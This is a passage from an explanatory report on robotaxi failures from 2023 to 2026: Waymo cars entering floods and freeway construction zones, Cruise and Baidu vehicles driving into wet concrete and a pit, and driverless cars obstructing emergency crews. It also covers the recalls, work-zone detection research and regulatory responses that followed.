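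Waymo said that National Weather Service alerts were only one of the inputs to its weather monitoring, but none of the other inputs kept this car off the flooded streets. Waymo did not answer when the newspaper also asked how a car would respond to flooding not caused by weather, such as a burst water main, which no forecast would predict.

### The pauses that followed

After the Atlanta incident, Waymo halted service there and in Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. It soon halted service in Nashville too, but service in some of the cities resumed within days, according to AccuWeather. Waymo also stopped freeway service that month, citing flooded roads and construction zones, according to the Miami Herald.

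A software recall does not by itself take cars off the road, but reports sometimes confuse the two. After the Atlanta flood, Waymo's cars kept carrying passengers as usual in cities outside the affected region, but CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) wrongly reported that Waymo had withdrawn all 3,791 vehicles.

San Antonio waited longest for passenger service to resume. In mid-May, Waymo's cars were driving themselves around the city again, but without passengers (Pope and Salazar, 2026, *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles*). Passengers could not ride again until September (Karlis, 2026, *Waymo resumes picking up San Antonio customers*).

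### San Francisco, 18 November 2026

Waymo had more notice before the next big test, a storm in San Francisco. It watched the storm approach for hours, reduced the number of cars on the road and kept in touch with emergency managers, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026). The city centre received 2.31 inches (58.7 mm) of rain, the most for that date since 1918 and close to the average for all of November.

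At about 10:20 that morning, water was spouting from manholes on Oak Street and had flooded two lanes. A Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use, according to *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026). The person who filmed the car said its lane was the shallowest of the flooded ones. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reported that another Waymo was disabled in a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard.

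Waymo paused its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. and resumed it the next day. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, said at least five of its cars had got stuck in flooded streets. One passenger's car stopped at a flooded junction, and staff tried for half an hour before they could move it remotely into the right-hand lane, according to Infobae. Another passenger, Edward Frazer, said his car had pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half and that he could no longer reach the support line, which he guessed was getting too many calls.

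These accounts differ from the one in San Antonio. Most of the cars seem to have recognised that something was wrong and stopped, and Frazer's did so repeatedly. Waymo may have made its software more cautious, or the streets may have been slower or the water conditions different. A handful of videos isn't enough to tell which.

Five days later, on 23 November, the company paused Bay Area service from 4 a.m., this time before the forecast storms and the year's highest tides arrived. It cited official advice to avoid nonessential travel, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company wrote, as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

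Pausing service like this is probably the most reliable protection available now. It works much better for large winter storms that forecasters can see days ahead than for a sudden downpour like Atlanta's. It also stops service on every dry street in the region, at a time when some people have good reasons not to drive themselves.

### Whether there is a final remedy

In a letter on 11 May 2026, NHTSA told Waymo that the company's recall report was incomplete because it did not describe a final remedy, and required Waymo to file an amended report (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026). No amended report appears to be public as of early December.

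Waymo changed its software before service returned to San Antonio in September. According to CultureMap San Antonio, it made its alerts respond faster to changing weather and improved the cars' ability to detect floodwater and adjust their route. Waymo opened the service there to everyone on 14 October, according to its *From the road* (2026).

It is unclear whether these updates are the final remedy or a step towards it. Waymo has not published how often the new software detects deep water, at what distance, or whether it estimates depth. During the San Francisco flood, the cars still could not handle flooded streets without disrupting traffic. This does not mean the update failed, since the recall called for the cars to stop for deep water.

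### Stopping for harmless water

The clearest reported case of the opposite error, stopping for water that the car could have crossed, occurred in early May 2026. A Waymo car blocked traffic on North Lamar in Austin, apparently because of water on the road. Witnesses said human drivers in the next lane had no trouble getting through, according to FOX 7 Austin.

It is still weak evidence, because nobody seems to have measured the water in front of the car, and the next lane may have been shallower, as one was under the bridge in Atlanta. The Oak Street case is similarly uncertain. Other drivers were using the open lanes, but the Waymo had stopped where water was coming up through the manholes, and a careful person might have hesitated there too. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026) described the cars as "seemingly unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water, and it is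 hard to tell from outside whether they were unable or unwilling.

Even so, unnecessary stops are likely, because shallow water is much more common than deep water. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the wet patches a fleet meets is too deep to cross, and that the software correctly classifies 95% of deep patches and 95% of shallow ones. Out of 10,000 patches, the cars would stop for 95 of the 100 deep ones and drive into the other five. They would also stop for 495 of the 9,900 shallow ones, so about five in six stops would be unnecessary.

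A company can make its cars drive into floodwater less often by accepting more unnecessary stops, or the reverse, but reducing both errors requires software that judges water better. After a recall for driving into floods, more unnecessary stops would be understandable, and probably right for a car with passengers. No company publishes how often its cars stop for water, so outsiders can't tell how large a problem unnecessary stops are.

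### How human drivers compare

People also misjudge floodwater, and some drown in their cars every year. None of the Waymo incidents above is known to have hurt anyone.

On the day of the San Francisco storm, firefighters rescued two people near Alemany and Bayshore boulevards. According to CBS News' *Heavy rain causes flooding in San Francisco Bay Area*, floodwater submerged two vehicles under an overpass in Berkeley, and crews in San Jose rescued a woman from her car and took a man out of the water by boat. The comparison is rough, but these people seem to have been in greater danger than the passengers of the stranded Waymos.

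The robotaxis probably got stuck more often relative to their number, though. Waymo operates hundreds of cars in the city. If 500 had been out that morning, five stuck cars would have been 1% of them, and the share of human drivers who got stuck was probably much lower. The figures aren't really comparable, because some of the Waymos had stopped short of deep water, and a human driver who stalls and restarts rarely makes the news. But they fit a pattern in which robotaxis obstruct traffic more often than human drivers do but end up in serious trouble less often.

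Human drivers have some advantages that better sensors would not provide. They may know which underpass floods every winter, and they can watch the car ahead go through before they try it. Robotaxis have a different advantage, because one company can keep its entire fleet off the road when a storm is coming. But a passenger already in a robotaxi when the water rises has less control than a driver would. Knudsen, for example, could see that the left lane was shallower but was not driving the car.

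## Wet concrete and closed roads

On 15 August 2023 a driverless car entered a block of Golden Gate Avenue in San Francisco where city workers were paving the street. After a short distance its front wheels sank into fresh concrete and it got stuck, according to *Cruise AV Robotaxi Gets Stuck In Wet Concrete In San Francisco* (Mihalascu, 2023). The car had no passengers and belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Five days earlier, California's utilities regulator had voted to let Cruise and Waymo run their driverless taxis in the city around the clock.

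Rachel Gordon of the city's public works department said that cones closed off the section of road and that workers with flags stood at either end. Nobody was hurt. The city had to repave the section at Cruise's expense, according to Autoblog's *Autonomous Cruise taxi drives through road construction site into freshly poured concrete* (2023).

Cruise confirmed that the car "drove into a construction area and stopped in wet concrete" and said it had recovered the vehicle. It did not explain the error at the time, and no later explanation appears to be public. Outsiders therefore don't know whether the software detected the cones or the workers, whether the car's map showed the roadworks, or whether remote staff helped choose the path.

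Most news reports repeated the explanation given by Paul Harvey, a resident who photographed the car and thought it had mistaken the concrete for road. His guess is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the car failed to stop at the cones, which it should have done however it classified the surface behind them. The software may have missed the cones, detected them but treated them as separate objects to steer around, or misread a worker's flag as permission to proceed. These are all inferences, and each possible fault would need a different repair.

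### Why fresh concrete looks like road

A car's sensors mainly measure shape, and fresh concrete has the same shape as a road. An open trench differs in height from the street, but that difference disappears once workers fill it and smooth the concrete level. Lidar may give even less warning of fresh concrete than of floodwater, which leaves a gap in the data, because concrete is duller and presumably reflects more of the light back to the sensor, as asphalt does.

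Wet concrete appears in a camera image as a grey patch, perhaps a little darker or shinier than its surroundings. City streets are full of such patches, most of them old repairs, damp spots or shadows. The important difference is whether the surface can bear the car's weight, which no sensor on the car can measure from a distance.

People can usually tell that concrete is wet from clues such as cones, tape, a mixer lorry or a worker kneeling with a trowel. Vision-language models like the one Waymo uses for rare scenes could in principle make the same inference, but Waymo does not appear to have published how well its model does this.

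A car doesn't have to recognise wet concrete if it reliably stays out of closed areas. But cones and barriers also mark the way through roadworks, so a car can't stop at every line of them. *WorkIng* (Xie, Rößle and colleagues, 2026) presents data recorded on a German motorway where roadworks had closed one whole carriageway and all traffic had to cross to the other side. A car that didn't leave its normal lanes there would have blocked everyone behind it.

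Human drivers also end up in wet concrete. On 12 May 2026, a driver in Milwaukee County, Wisconsin, got out, moved a barricade aside, knowingly drove onto the closed road and got stuck, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Driver Removes Barricade, Gets Vehicle Stuck in Freshly Poured Concrete*.

### A pit in Chongqing and delivery vans in concrete

In August 2025, a robotaxi fell into an open pit in the Yongchuan district of Chongqing, China, though an open pit should be easier to detect than fresh concrete. The car belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The pit was three metres deep, and the only passenger climbed out unharmed on a ladder bystanders lowered, according to The Standard's *Baidu self driving taxi falls into 3m pit in Chongqing*.

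The fall is well documented. TimesLIVE's *Baidu robotaxi falls into construction pit in China* (2025) reported that Reuters had verified the location of the videos, though accounts differ on whether it happened on 6 or 7 August. The cause is unknown. Witnesses said that barricades and warning signs surrounded the pit, but nobody has established whether the car hit a barrier or went through a gap. Baidu responded that its fleet had driven more than 100 million kilometres without an accident for which it was liable. Even if that is true, it is very little evidence of how the cars deal with holes in the road.

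Lidar is worse at detecting pits than their depth might suggest. Suppose a sensor is two metres above the road and 20 metres from a pit that is four metres across. A laser pulse that just clears the near edge drops another 40 centimetres before it reaches the far wall (4 × 2 ÷ 20 = 0.4 metres), so the lidar records only the top 40 centimetres of that wall and none of the pit's floor. From 40 metres away, it records only the top 20 centimetres. It is unclear whether this mattered in Chongqing, where the barricades should have been enough warning.

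Driverless delivery vans in China have made the same mistake as the Cruise car. One van, operated by the courier company ZTO, got stuck after driving through wet cement, according to Futurism's *Capitalist Roader*. The Express Tribune's *Driverless delivery vans in China go viral for causing road chaos* described other footage of vans driving through fresh concrete while workers tried to stop them. The evidence is weaker than the number of news articles suggests, because many of them seem to describe the same few viral clips. TechSpot's *Hilarious viral video shows driverless delivery vans* also noted that the recording dates were unclear. Still, the clips suggest that the problem isn't specific to one company's software.

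### How a map goes out of date

When a crew digs up a street, a self-driving car's detailed map still shows open lanes, and the car may plan a route through the site. The first car to arrive has to detect the change with its own sensors. The company can then update the map for the rest of the fleet, but the update goes out of date when the crew moves its cones. Xie and colleagues drove through the same German roadworks twice, about a week apart, and found that the layout had changed slightly.

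The software also needs a way to choose between the map and the sensors when they disagree. If it relies too heavily on the map, the car drives into the closure. If it treats every cone as a sign of a closure, the car may stop or turn back because of a few that a crew forgot to collect.

Road authorities could help by publishing closures in a form that cars can use. Scott Moura, a transport researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said that agencies that run construction projects were already working to feed information into data exchanges that connect directly to vehicles, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *San Francisco man says he feared for his life*. Such a feed would work best for closures planned days ahead, and would be less useful when a pipe bursts or a crew starts early or closes an extra lane.

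Driving without a detailed map has its own risks. In the summer of 2026 a Tesla robotaxi in Austin, with nobody in the driver's seat, crept towards plastic posts that marked off a kerb extension, backed up, crept forward again and drove through them. TechRadar's *Tesla Robotaxi crashes into bollards as Cybercab public testing looms* reports that Street View images show the posts in place since at least February 2024, and suggests that Tesla's mapping is more likely to be at fault than its sensors. The car's hesitation suggests that it had detected something. It is unclear whether a remote operator approved the final move.

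### The freeway recall of June 2026

In June 2026 Waymo recalled all 3,871 of its fifth-generation systems that could drive on freeways without a human, because they might enter freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed. Waymo's report to NHTSA describes two sets of events.

The earlier set of events took place in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. In each, a car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the cars detect and respond to closures.

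Then, on 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes where construction was under way. Crews usually space freeway cones several car lengths apart, so a car can pass between them without touching one. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

Elliot Slade, a passenger, had a similar ride on Highway 101 that month, though it is unclear whether his car was one of the seven. He told ABC7 that the car tried to merge into other lanes, then steered into a construction zone and sped up (*California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, 2026). "There were signs. There were lights. There were cones," he said. Highway patrol officers followed and shouted at the Waymo to stop. The Waymo eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential neighbourhood.

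Waymo gave two possible causes for the defect, one of which was that the software failed to recognise the construction zone. That failure seems to explain the Phoenix events, since Waymo wrote that the cars "did not recognize" the ramp closure signs.

The other was that the software wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo did not name these hazards, but they could include a slow lorry or a car merging too closely. A closed lane is usually empty, so software trying to avoid a collision may rate it as the safest place to go. Slade's account of a car that tried to merge before it entered the zone fits this explanation, but a passenger can't tell what the software detected.

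For the Bay Area events, Waymo listed the two causes with "and/or" between them and left the form's separate cause field blank. The remedy covers both causes.

| Part of the remedy | What it addresses |
|---|---|
| Better recognition of freeway construction zones | Failure to recognise the zone |
| Operational changes to identify planned construction zones and reduce the chance of entering them | Failure to recognise the zone, since the car no longer depends only on its own sensors |
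| Higher priority for construction zones over other freeway hazards | Wrong priorities |
| Lower speed when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone | Neither cause; limits the danger after entry |
| Better response to emergency vehicles when the car may be in a construction zone | Neither cause; may help police to stop a car like Slade's |
| More remote assistance after a car enters a construction zone | Neither cause; helps to get the car out |

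Half of the remedy deals with cars that have already entered a construction zone, which seems sensible because preventing every entry is hard. The software slows the car when it "may be" in a zone, so detection doesn't have to be certain, but the car won't slow down if the software misses the zone entirely. With gentle braking of 3 metres per second squared, a car needs about 141 metres to stop from 65 mph but only about 21 metres from 25 mph.

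Waymo described the remedy only in general terms in its first report to NHTSA, dated 17 June, and gave the details in an amended version on 2 July. It began updating the cars on 16 June, and every car that could drive without a human had the new software by 29 June. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June. Waymo's disclosure of this remedy was much clearer than in the flood recall, for which no final remedy appears to be public.

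Waymo issued another recall over closed freeway lanes in November. It had introduced measures after the Phoenix events, in the June update and again on 6 November, but cars entered closed lanes again each time. These failures may still have become rarer per freeway mile. Nobody outside the company can check, because Waymo's public crash comparison leaves out freeways.

### Research on recognising work zones

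Researchers have begun to build datasets of roadworks because general driving datasets contain few examples. One of the largest, ROADWork, has labelled images and videos from thousands of work zones in several American cities, according to *WZPlanner* (2026). It was recorded with ordinary cameras, without lidar.

Xie and colleagues used a car with a lidar as well as six cameras. They drove it 32 kilometres, by day and by night, through and around one stretch of German motorway roadworks 6 to 7 kilometres long. Human annotators followed 6,044 objects through more than 12,000 frames and drew 227,399 boxes, each marking one object in one frame. About 69,000 of the boxes were around barriers and other work-zone equipment. The researchers also built simulated work zones that follow the rules of six countries or regions, since signs and the colours of temporary lane markings differ between them.

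They then trained three detection programs, each on different data, and tested them all on the real roadworks. The scores below are for daytime and show "mean average precision", which is higher when a program finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms, up to a maximum of 1.

| Training data | Lidar only | Cameras only | Lidar and cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
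| Simulated driving, mostly work zones | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| The real roadworks | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| All three | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.83 |

The three programs did badly unless they had trained on real roadworks. Extra sensors did not make up for a lack of that training, since the program that used both lidar and cameras scored lowest after training on ordinary driving. Simulated data was of little use alone but helped when the researchers combined it with real data.

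Even the best scores probably overstate how well the programs would work elsewhere, because the training and test recordings came from the same stretch of motorway. The scores also average results for cars, lorries and barriers, so they don't show how well the programs detect a closure.

Xie and colleagues separately tested how well programs could outline each object in the ROADWork images. Three general-purpose image models with no training on roadworks scored between 0.2 and 4.2 out of 100. A program trained on ROADWork scored 38.0, and adding simulated images raised this to 43.2. The general-purpose models are a few years old, and newer ones would probably do better.

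The researchers also tested two programs that plan a car's path. After training on the real roadworks, the programs chose a path that would hit something within two seconds in 5 to 6% of daytime frames. This is not a crash rate, because the programs worked from recordings and could not correct their course as a moving car would. Adding simulated work zones to the training data cut the daytime collision rate, averaged over three time horizons, from 2.14% to 1.17% for one program and from 1.87% to 1.09% for the other.

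A self-driving car has to detect cones and also work out which side of them is closed. *WZPlanner* describes a program that tries to jointly predict the lane boundaries, the edges of the work zone and possible paths through it. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Road Construction Zones* (2026) records how human drivers steer through work zones so that software can learn from them.

Most existing systems analyze one image at a time and don't distinguish between approaching a work zone, entering it, driving through it and leaving it, according to *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026). The right action depends on the stage, because a car still approaching a closed lane can merge out of it, but one already between the cones and the workers may need to slow down and get help.

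None of these results would necessarily have kept a car out of the concrete on Golden Gate Avenue. Xie and colleagues sorted the objects they labelled in the real roadworks into nine classes, eight for road users and one for barriers. No class covers the state of the road surface. A program trained on these labels could learn to recognise a building site by its barriers and stay out, but it would not learn to recognise wet concrete.

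## Blocking firefighters, police and ambulances

Road crews usually plan closures days ahead, but firefighters close a road within minutes with hoses, tape, cones and the fire engine itself, and they change the closure as the emergency develops. A driverless car's map is no help at such a scene, and the car's mistakes there mostly endanger people outside it.

### San Francisco's reports, 2022 to 2023

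The San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence* reports are the most detailed early record of these mistakes. The first describes Engine 12 on its way to a fire at 4:06 a.m. on 5 April 2022, when it found a rubbish truck stopped in its lane. The engine would normally have gone round it, but a Cruise car with nobody in the driver's seat came the other way and stopped alongside. The engine was stuck until the rubbish collector ran back and moved his truck.

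By 8 August 2023 the department had 55 such reports, most of them written since May, according to the local news site Mission Local. In June it had introduced a separate form for incidents involving driverless cars, with spaces for the company's name, the number of cars and how long the company took to respond.

About half of the incidents up to mid-July 2023 happened at an emergency scene or a training exercise. Roughly three in ten involved crews travelling to or from a call, and most of the rest were outside fire stations, where cars blocked engines from leaving or trucks from backing in.

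On 21 March 2023, a storm brought down trees and the overhead wires that power the city's trolleybuses. Firefighters closed a block of Clay Street with tape and warning boards. Two Cruise cars drove through the tape, caught a low-hanging wire on their roof equipment and dragged it half a block uphill, through a second line of tape, until the tension in the wire stopped them. The transit agency had already cut the power. Cruise employees had to reverse the cars manually to free the wire.

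On 20 April a Cruise car drove slowly towards an active fire on Sacramento Street, coming close to the hoses and to a firefighter who was supplying water to the lead engine. An officer had someone put a block against the car's front wheel and phoned Cruise. The company's operator took about eight to ten minutes to back the car out while the officer held up traffic.

Before dawn on 14 July, Truck 5 reached a fully occupied apartment building on Post Street with fire coming out of a top-floor window. A Cruise car had stopped in the middle of the road with its hazard lights on, blocking both places where the truck could have raised its ladder. The crew waited 30 seconds, gave up and parked on the far side of the street. The car drove off once the truck was out of its way.

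The firefighters wrote these reports themselves, sometimes days later, and the times are estimates. Nobody recorded the encounters that went well. Both companies' software changed a great deal afterwards, and Cruise no longer runs a taxi service. But the reports show where encounters went wrong in more detail than most news stories do.

### Sirens and flashing lights

A self-driving car first has to detect an emergency vehicle, preferably before it comes into view. On 11 June 2023, a fire truck was crossing Leavenworth Street against a red light at about 10 mph, with its lights and siren on. Human drivers in the lanes on either side stopped before the junction. A Cruise car in the middle lane entered the junction and stopped a few feet from the truck's rear wheels.

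Other cars detected the emergency vehicle but responded badly. A veteran firefighter told Mission Local in 2023 that driverless cars "just stop dead in the middle of the road" when they encounter lights and sirens. On 15 June that year, a Waymo car stopped on a freeway when a fire engine approached with its lights on. The crew worried that other traffic would hit the car, so they switched off their emergency lights to get it to drive on.

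Stopping is often right, since drivers are supposed to pull over for emergency vehicles, but it fails where there is no room to pass. In May 2026 a Waymo car on a narrow San Francisco street moved to the right and stopped for an ambulance that was not on an emergency run. The ambulance scraped the stopped car while squeezing past, according to a federal crash report that Platform Aeronaut reproduces. Nobody was reported hurt. A driver who knew the street might have waited at a wider spot.

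### Hoses, tape, flares and smoke

At the scene, the car has to recognise objects that are small or flimsy but important. A three-inch hose lying 30 metres away takes up only about 0.15 degrees of a sensor's vertical view, so few laser pulses will hit it. A car can easily drive over the hose, but that can damage it or interrupt the water supply to firefighters inside a building.

Detecting a hose doesn't always stop a car from driving over it. In June 2022 a driverless car stopped at hoses full of water on Anza Street, then accelerated to 10 or 15 mph and drove over them. During a drill in April 2023, a Cruise car stopped at a line of cones, then drove past them and through the stream of water from a hose. In both cases the software seems to have detected an obstacle but treated it as passable, much as Waymo's software slowed for the floodwater in San Antonio and then continued.

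Flares do not always stop the cars either. In February 2023, after an explosion and fire in the city's Sunset District, a police officer put a burning flare in front of a Waymo car that was inching towards a fire hose. According to Mission Local, the car kept moving through the smoke until officers managed to shift it into park.

In April of that year, a fire department reviewer noted that fire engine drivers could not be expected to set out cones or flares at every fire to warn self-driving cars. Human drivers don't need them, because a fire engine with its lights on and people running with hoses make it obvious that there is an emergency.

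### Hand signals

Police officers and firefighters often direct traffic by hand, and their signals override traffic lights and lane markings. A car has to pick out the person in charge, work out whether a gesture is meant for it, and remember the instruction.

*Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an AutoSpies summary of the company's recall filing, describes a collision on 8 May 2026 at a junction where officers were directing traffic. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from view and the junction appeared clear, so the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A federal crash report from Austin that month, on Platform Aeronaut, probably describes the same collision. It gives the Waymo's speed as 8 mph and lists property damage but no injuries.

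It is hard for self-driving software to determine how long an officer's order to stop applies. The order still applies when a bus passes in front of the officer, but not when the officer has gone home and the traffic lights are working again. A person judges from context which has happened. If the software drops the order too soon, the car drives into crossing traffic, and if it keeps the order too long, the car blocks the junction.

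Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over the fault (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). It began sending out new software in mid-September and finished on 6 November, about two weeks before the recall became public. Waymo does not appear to have published how the new software determines that an instruction has ended, or how often it gets this wrong.

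On the day Waymo finished the update, one of its cars misread another kind of police signal. California Highway Patrol officers were driving slowly across the lanes of Interstate 280 to hold back traffic while colleagues cleared debris. The Waymo tried to pass them, and officers had to block it with their vehicles, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. Rivers reports that it drove briefly onto the shoulder. The update dealt with hand signals at junctions, so this incident doesn't show that it failed. On the freeway, the officers were signalling through the way they drove. Overtaking a slow vehicle is normally reasonable, so the software needed to recognise why these vehicles were slow.

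The incident was one of two that led to California's freeway ban, according to Kelety (2026) in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

### Choosing where to go

A car that has recognized all this still needs somewhere to go, and the best place depends on what the crew will do next. A ladder truck needs space beside the building, and firefighters need space behind the truck to pull out the ladders. Engines need a clear path for hoses. On Pine Street in April 2023, a firefighter waved for a Cruise car to go round an engine. The car eventually moved forward to within about six feet of the engine's rear, which left it closer to a hose and with less room to turn.

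Narrow streets make the choice harder. On Jackson Street in June 2023, two Cruise cars approached each other in the only lane that the fire engines had left open, and both stopped. Eventually, one backed up awkwardly and let the other through. On 9th Avenue the next month, another Cruise car blocked several emergency vehicles, including an ambulance, for about ten minutes while it made small movements in every direction to turn round.

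Drivers sometimes have to break ordinary traffic rules in an emergency. In August 2025, during a grass fire beside Interstate 280, highway patrol officers told drivers to reverse along the freeway, and a Waymo car could not do it. An officer spent about 30 minutes moving it to a car park, according to The Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news digest that cites TechCrunch.

The firefighter who reported the Jackson Street incident suggested a simpler approach, programming the cars to go round the block when they detect an emergency scene. The firefighter pointed out that most human drivers do this, if only to avoid a traffic jam. A car that turns away early doesn't need to interpret hoses or gestures. The approach won't work for a car that is already on the block or trapped behind other traffic.

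### How crews move a stopped car

Once a car has stopped in the way, firefighters and police usually try hand signals first. If those don't work, they knock on the window until it opens, or use a speaker on the car, to talk to the company's staff. The staff then try to move the car remotely. If that fails, someone has to get in and drive it.

Each step can take minutes. These are some of the times that responders reported.

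| Incident | How the car moved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise car on top of a hose, January 2023 | Remote staff moved it after a firefighter spoke to them | About 5 more minutes |
| Waymo car in front of a battalion chief's vehicle, March 2023 | By itself | About 1 minute |
| Cruise car behind fire vehicles on Bush Street, May 2023 | By itself | About 20 minutes |
| Waymo car near a building alarm on Noe Street, May 2023 | By itself, after staff said that a person would have to come | About 6 minutes |
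| Waymo car outside Fire Station 2, 5 June 2023 | Remote staff, while a firefighter sat in the car | Over 2 minutes |
| Waymo car outside Fire Station 2, 7 June 2023 | Staff switched it to manual driving | Over 8 minutes |
| Waymo car at a freeway fire, August 2025 | A police officer moved it | About 30 minutes |

In the fifth case, Engine 2 had an urgent call to someone who was short of breath. The Waymo's passenger got out and walked away, leaving the car in front of the engine. A firefighter climbed in and reached a Waymo employee, but the employee was "flustered" and struggled to override the car.

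Firefighters also improvised. One smashed a Cruise car's window in January 2023 after shouting at it twice, and another left a traffic cone on a car's bonnet to keep it still until an employee arrived. Wheel blocks worked on Sacramento Street, but two months later a Waymo car drove over one on Haight Street.

It has become easier for emergency crews to drive a stopped robotaxi out of the way. In April 2023 a Waymo employee refused to let firefighters move a car that was blocking a narrow street, and said a technician would have to come. By 2026 police officers were driving the cars away themselves in Austin and, according to The Machine Herald, in Nashville. But they can only do this if the car has a steering wheel and pedals. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, builds cars without them, and in June 2026 NHTSA removed its requirement for foot-operated brakes in driverless cars, according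 to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. Crews will depend more on remote staff to move such cars.

### Austin, 2026

In the best-known recent case, on 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance that was trying to reach a deadly shooting on West Sixth Street in Austin. In a bystander's video, the car inches forward without clearing the road, and an officer appears to talk to the company through the car's speaker before getting in and driving it away, according to CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self-driving cars in emergencies*.

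Waymo said that the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way and that a nearby officer helped. That may well be true, but the U-turn itself could have blocked the ambulance, because a car halfway through one lies across the road.

Robert Luckritz, the chief of the local ambulance service, said that his crews reached the scene within 57 seconds and that he did not believe the delay had affected any patient's outcome. He had no obvious reason to protect Waymo, since he was also raising concerns with the company. But the first crews presumably took another route or arrived before the car stopped. If the blocked ambulance had been the only one nearby, the same delay could have mattered much more.

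On 29 April, WIRED reported that emergency responders had told NHTSA that the cars' performance was "backsliding". Their experience should be taken seriously, but it can't by itself show whether the cars are driving worse or there are just more of them on the road. If a fleet doubles its mileage and each car blocks crews a third less often per mile, crews will still see a third more incidents. Performance can also get worse, as it did when a Waymo software release introduced the school bus fault.

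### NHTSA's letter of July 2026

NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless cars on 8 July 2026, describing "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews over the previous several months. Jonathan Morrison, who runs the agency, said cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. San Francisco's firefighters had reported most of these failures three years earlier.

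Morrison called the inability to detect emergency scenes and respond properly a "functional insufficiency", so a company could not answer the complaint by showing that nothing on the car had broken. He also wrote that these scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'"

He was right about how often emergency scenes occur. If a car passes one every 50,000 miles, a fleet of Waymo's present size would meet about 120 a week. The problem is hard because, as developers could fairly reply, every scene has a different arrangement of vehicles, hoses and people, so many are still new to the software. But human drivers also meet each scene for the first time and usually find a way round, so this difficulty is not a good reason to treat the problem as an exception.

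The letter had little legal force. Fischer (2026) points out in *Green Lights and Red Flags* that it named no company, set no performance standard and told developers to bring their solutions to meetings that the agency would schedule by the end of the month. Morrison noted that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews face fines and even jail, but it was unclear how NHTSA would punish a company for the same thing. The agency had not opened an investigation into the issue when Axios published *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* that month. Waymo declined to comment.

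Neither NHTSA nor the companies appear to have published the companies' proposals. On 30 July the agency announced a public docket (a file for comments and evidence) for its first update of federal guidance on driverless cars since 2017. Fischer lists remote assistance and encounters with emergency crews among the docket's topics. The agency also announced $5 million over three years towards a national performance standard, and gave Zoox permission to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years. Morrison told Reuters that NHTSA would use its enforcement powers if the problems continued, according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles*.

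In October the agency proposed standards for cyan lamps that would mark a car as driverless. It said the lamps would help police and emergency crews, but they would be optional, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026). With a lamp, a firefighter could tell that there was no driver to signal to, but would still need another way to get the car moved.

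The November recall over hand signals is the most concrete result so far. AutoSpies reports that it followed talks between NHTSA and Waymo about how robotaxis should respond to people directing traffic. Waymo had started updating its software before the recall, so it is hard to tell how much the agency's pressure contributed. Incidents continued after the letter, including a standoff between a fire engine and a driverless car in Austin on 14 September and the Interstate 280 incident in November.

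### Training and response plans

Companies have long relied on teaching emergency crews how to handle their cars. According to Mission Local, by early 2022 Cruise had made a 19-minute video with local firefighters and police that repeatedly told viewers to call a phone number and defer to the company's specialists. The video also showed how to cut through a disabled car without getting an electric shock.

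Such training helps crews free a passenger or disconnect a battery. It is less useful for keeping a car out of the way, and it gives crews an extra job during an emergency. "It is not our job to babysit their vehicles," San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told state regulators in August 2023.

California has required companies to give police a response plan since 2018, so all of San Francisco's incidents happened with such plans in place, which suggests that a plan alone won't prevent many of them. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes new state rules that require much more detail, including how to tell whether a car is driving itself, how to immobilise it and how to move it. Texas adopted rules in 2026 that require licences and emergency response plans because robotaxis had blocked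 crews there, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

### The 30-second rule

Since 1 July 2026, companies in California have had to answer a dedicated emergency phone line within 30 seconds whenever their cars are on public roads. They must also provide a two-way voice link for crews near the car and answer it within the same time limit. The person who answers must know the car's situation. The San Francisco blackout of December 2025 showed the need for these rules, as one of the city's calls to Waymo spent 53 minutes on hold.

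The rule limits how long crews wait for an answer, but not how long the car then takes to move. In several of the 2023 incidents, most of the reported delay came after someone had answered. On Roanoke Street that April, a firefighter told a Waymo employee to direct the car into a driveway so that a ladder truck could get past. The employee replied, "yes, I understand," but the car didn't move, and the truck had to back out and take another street.

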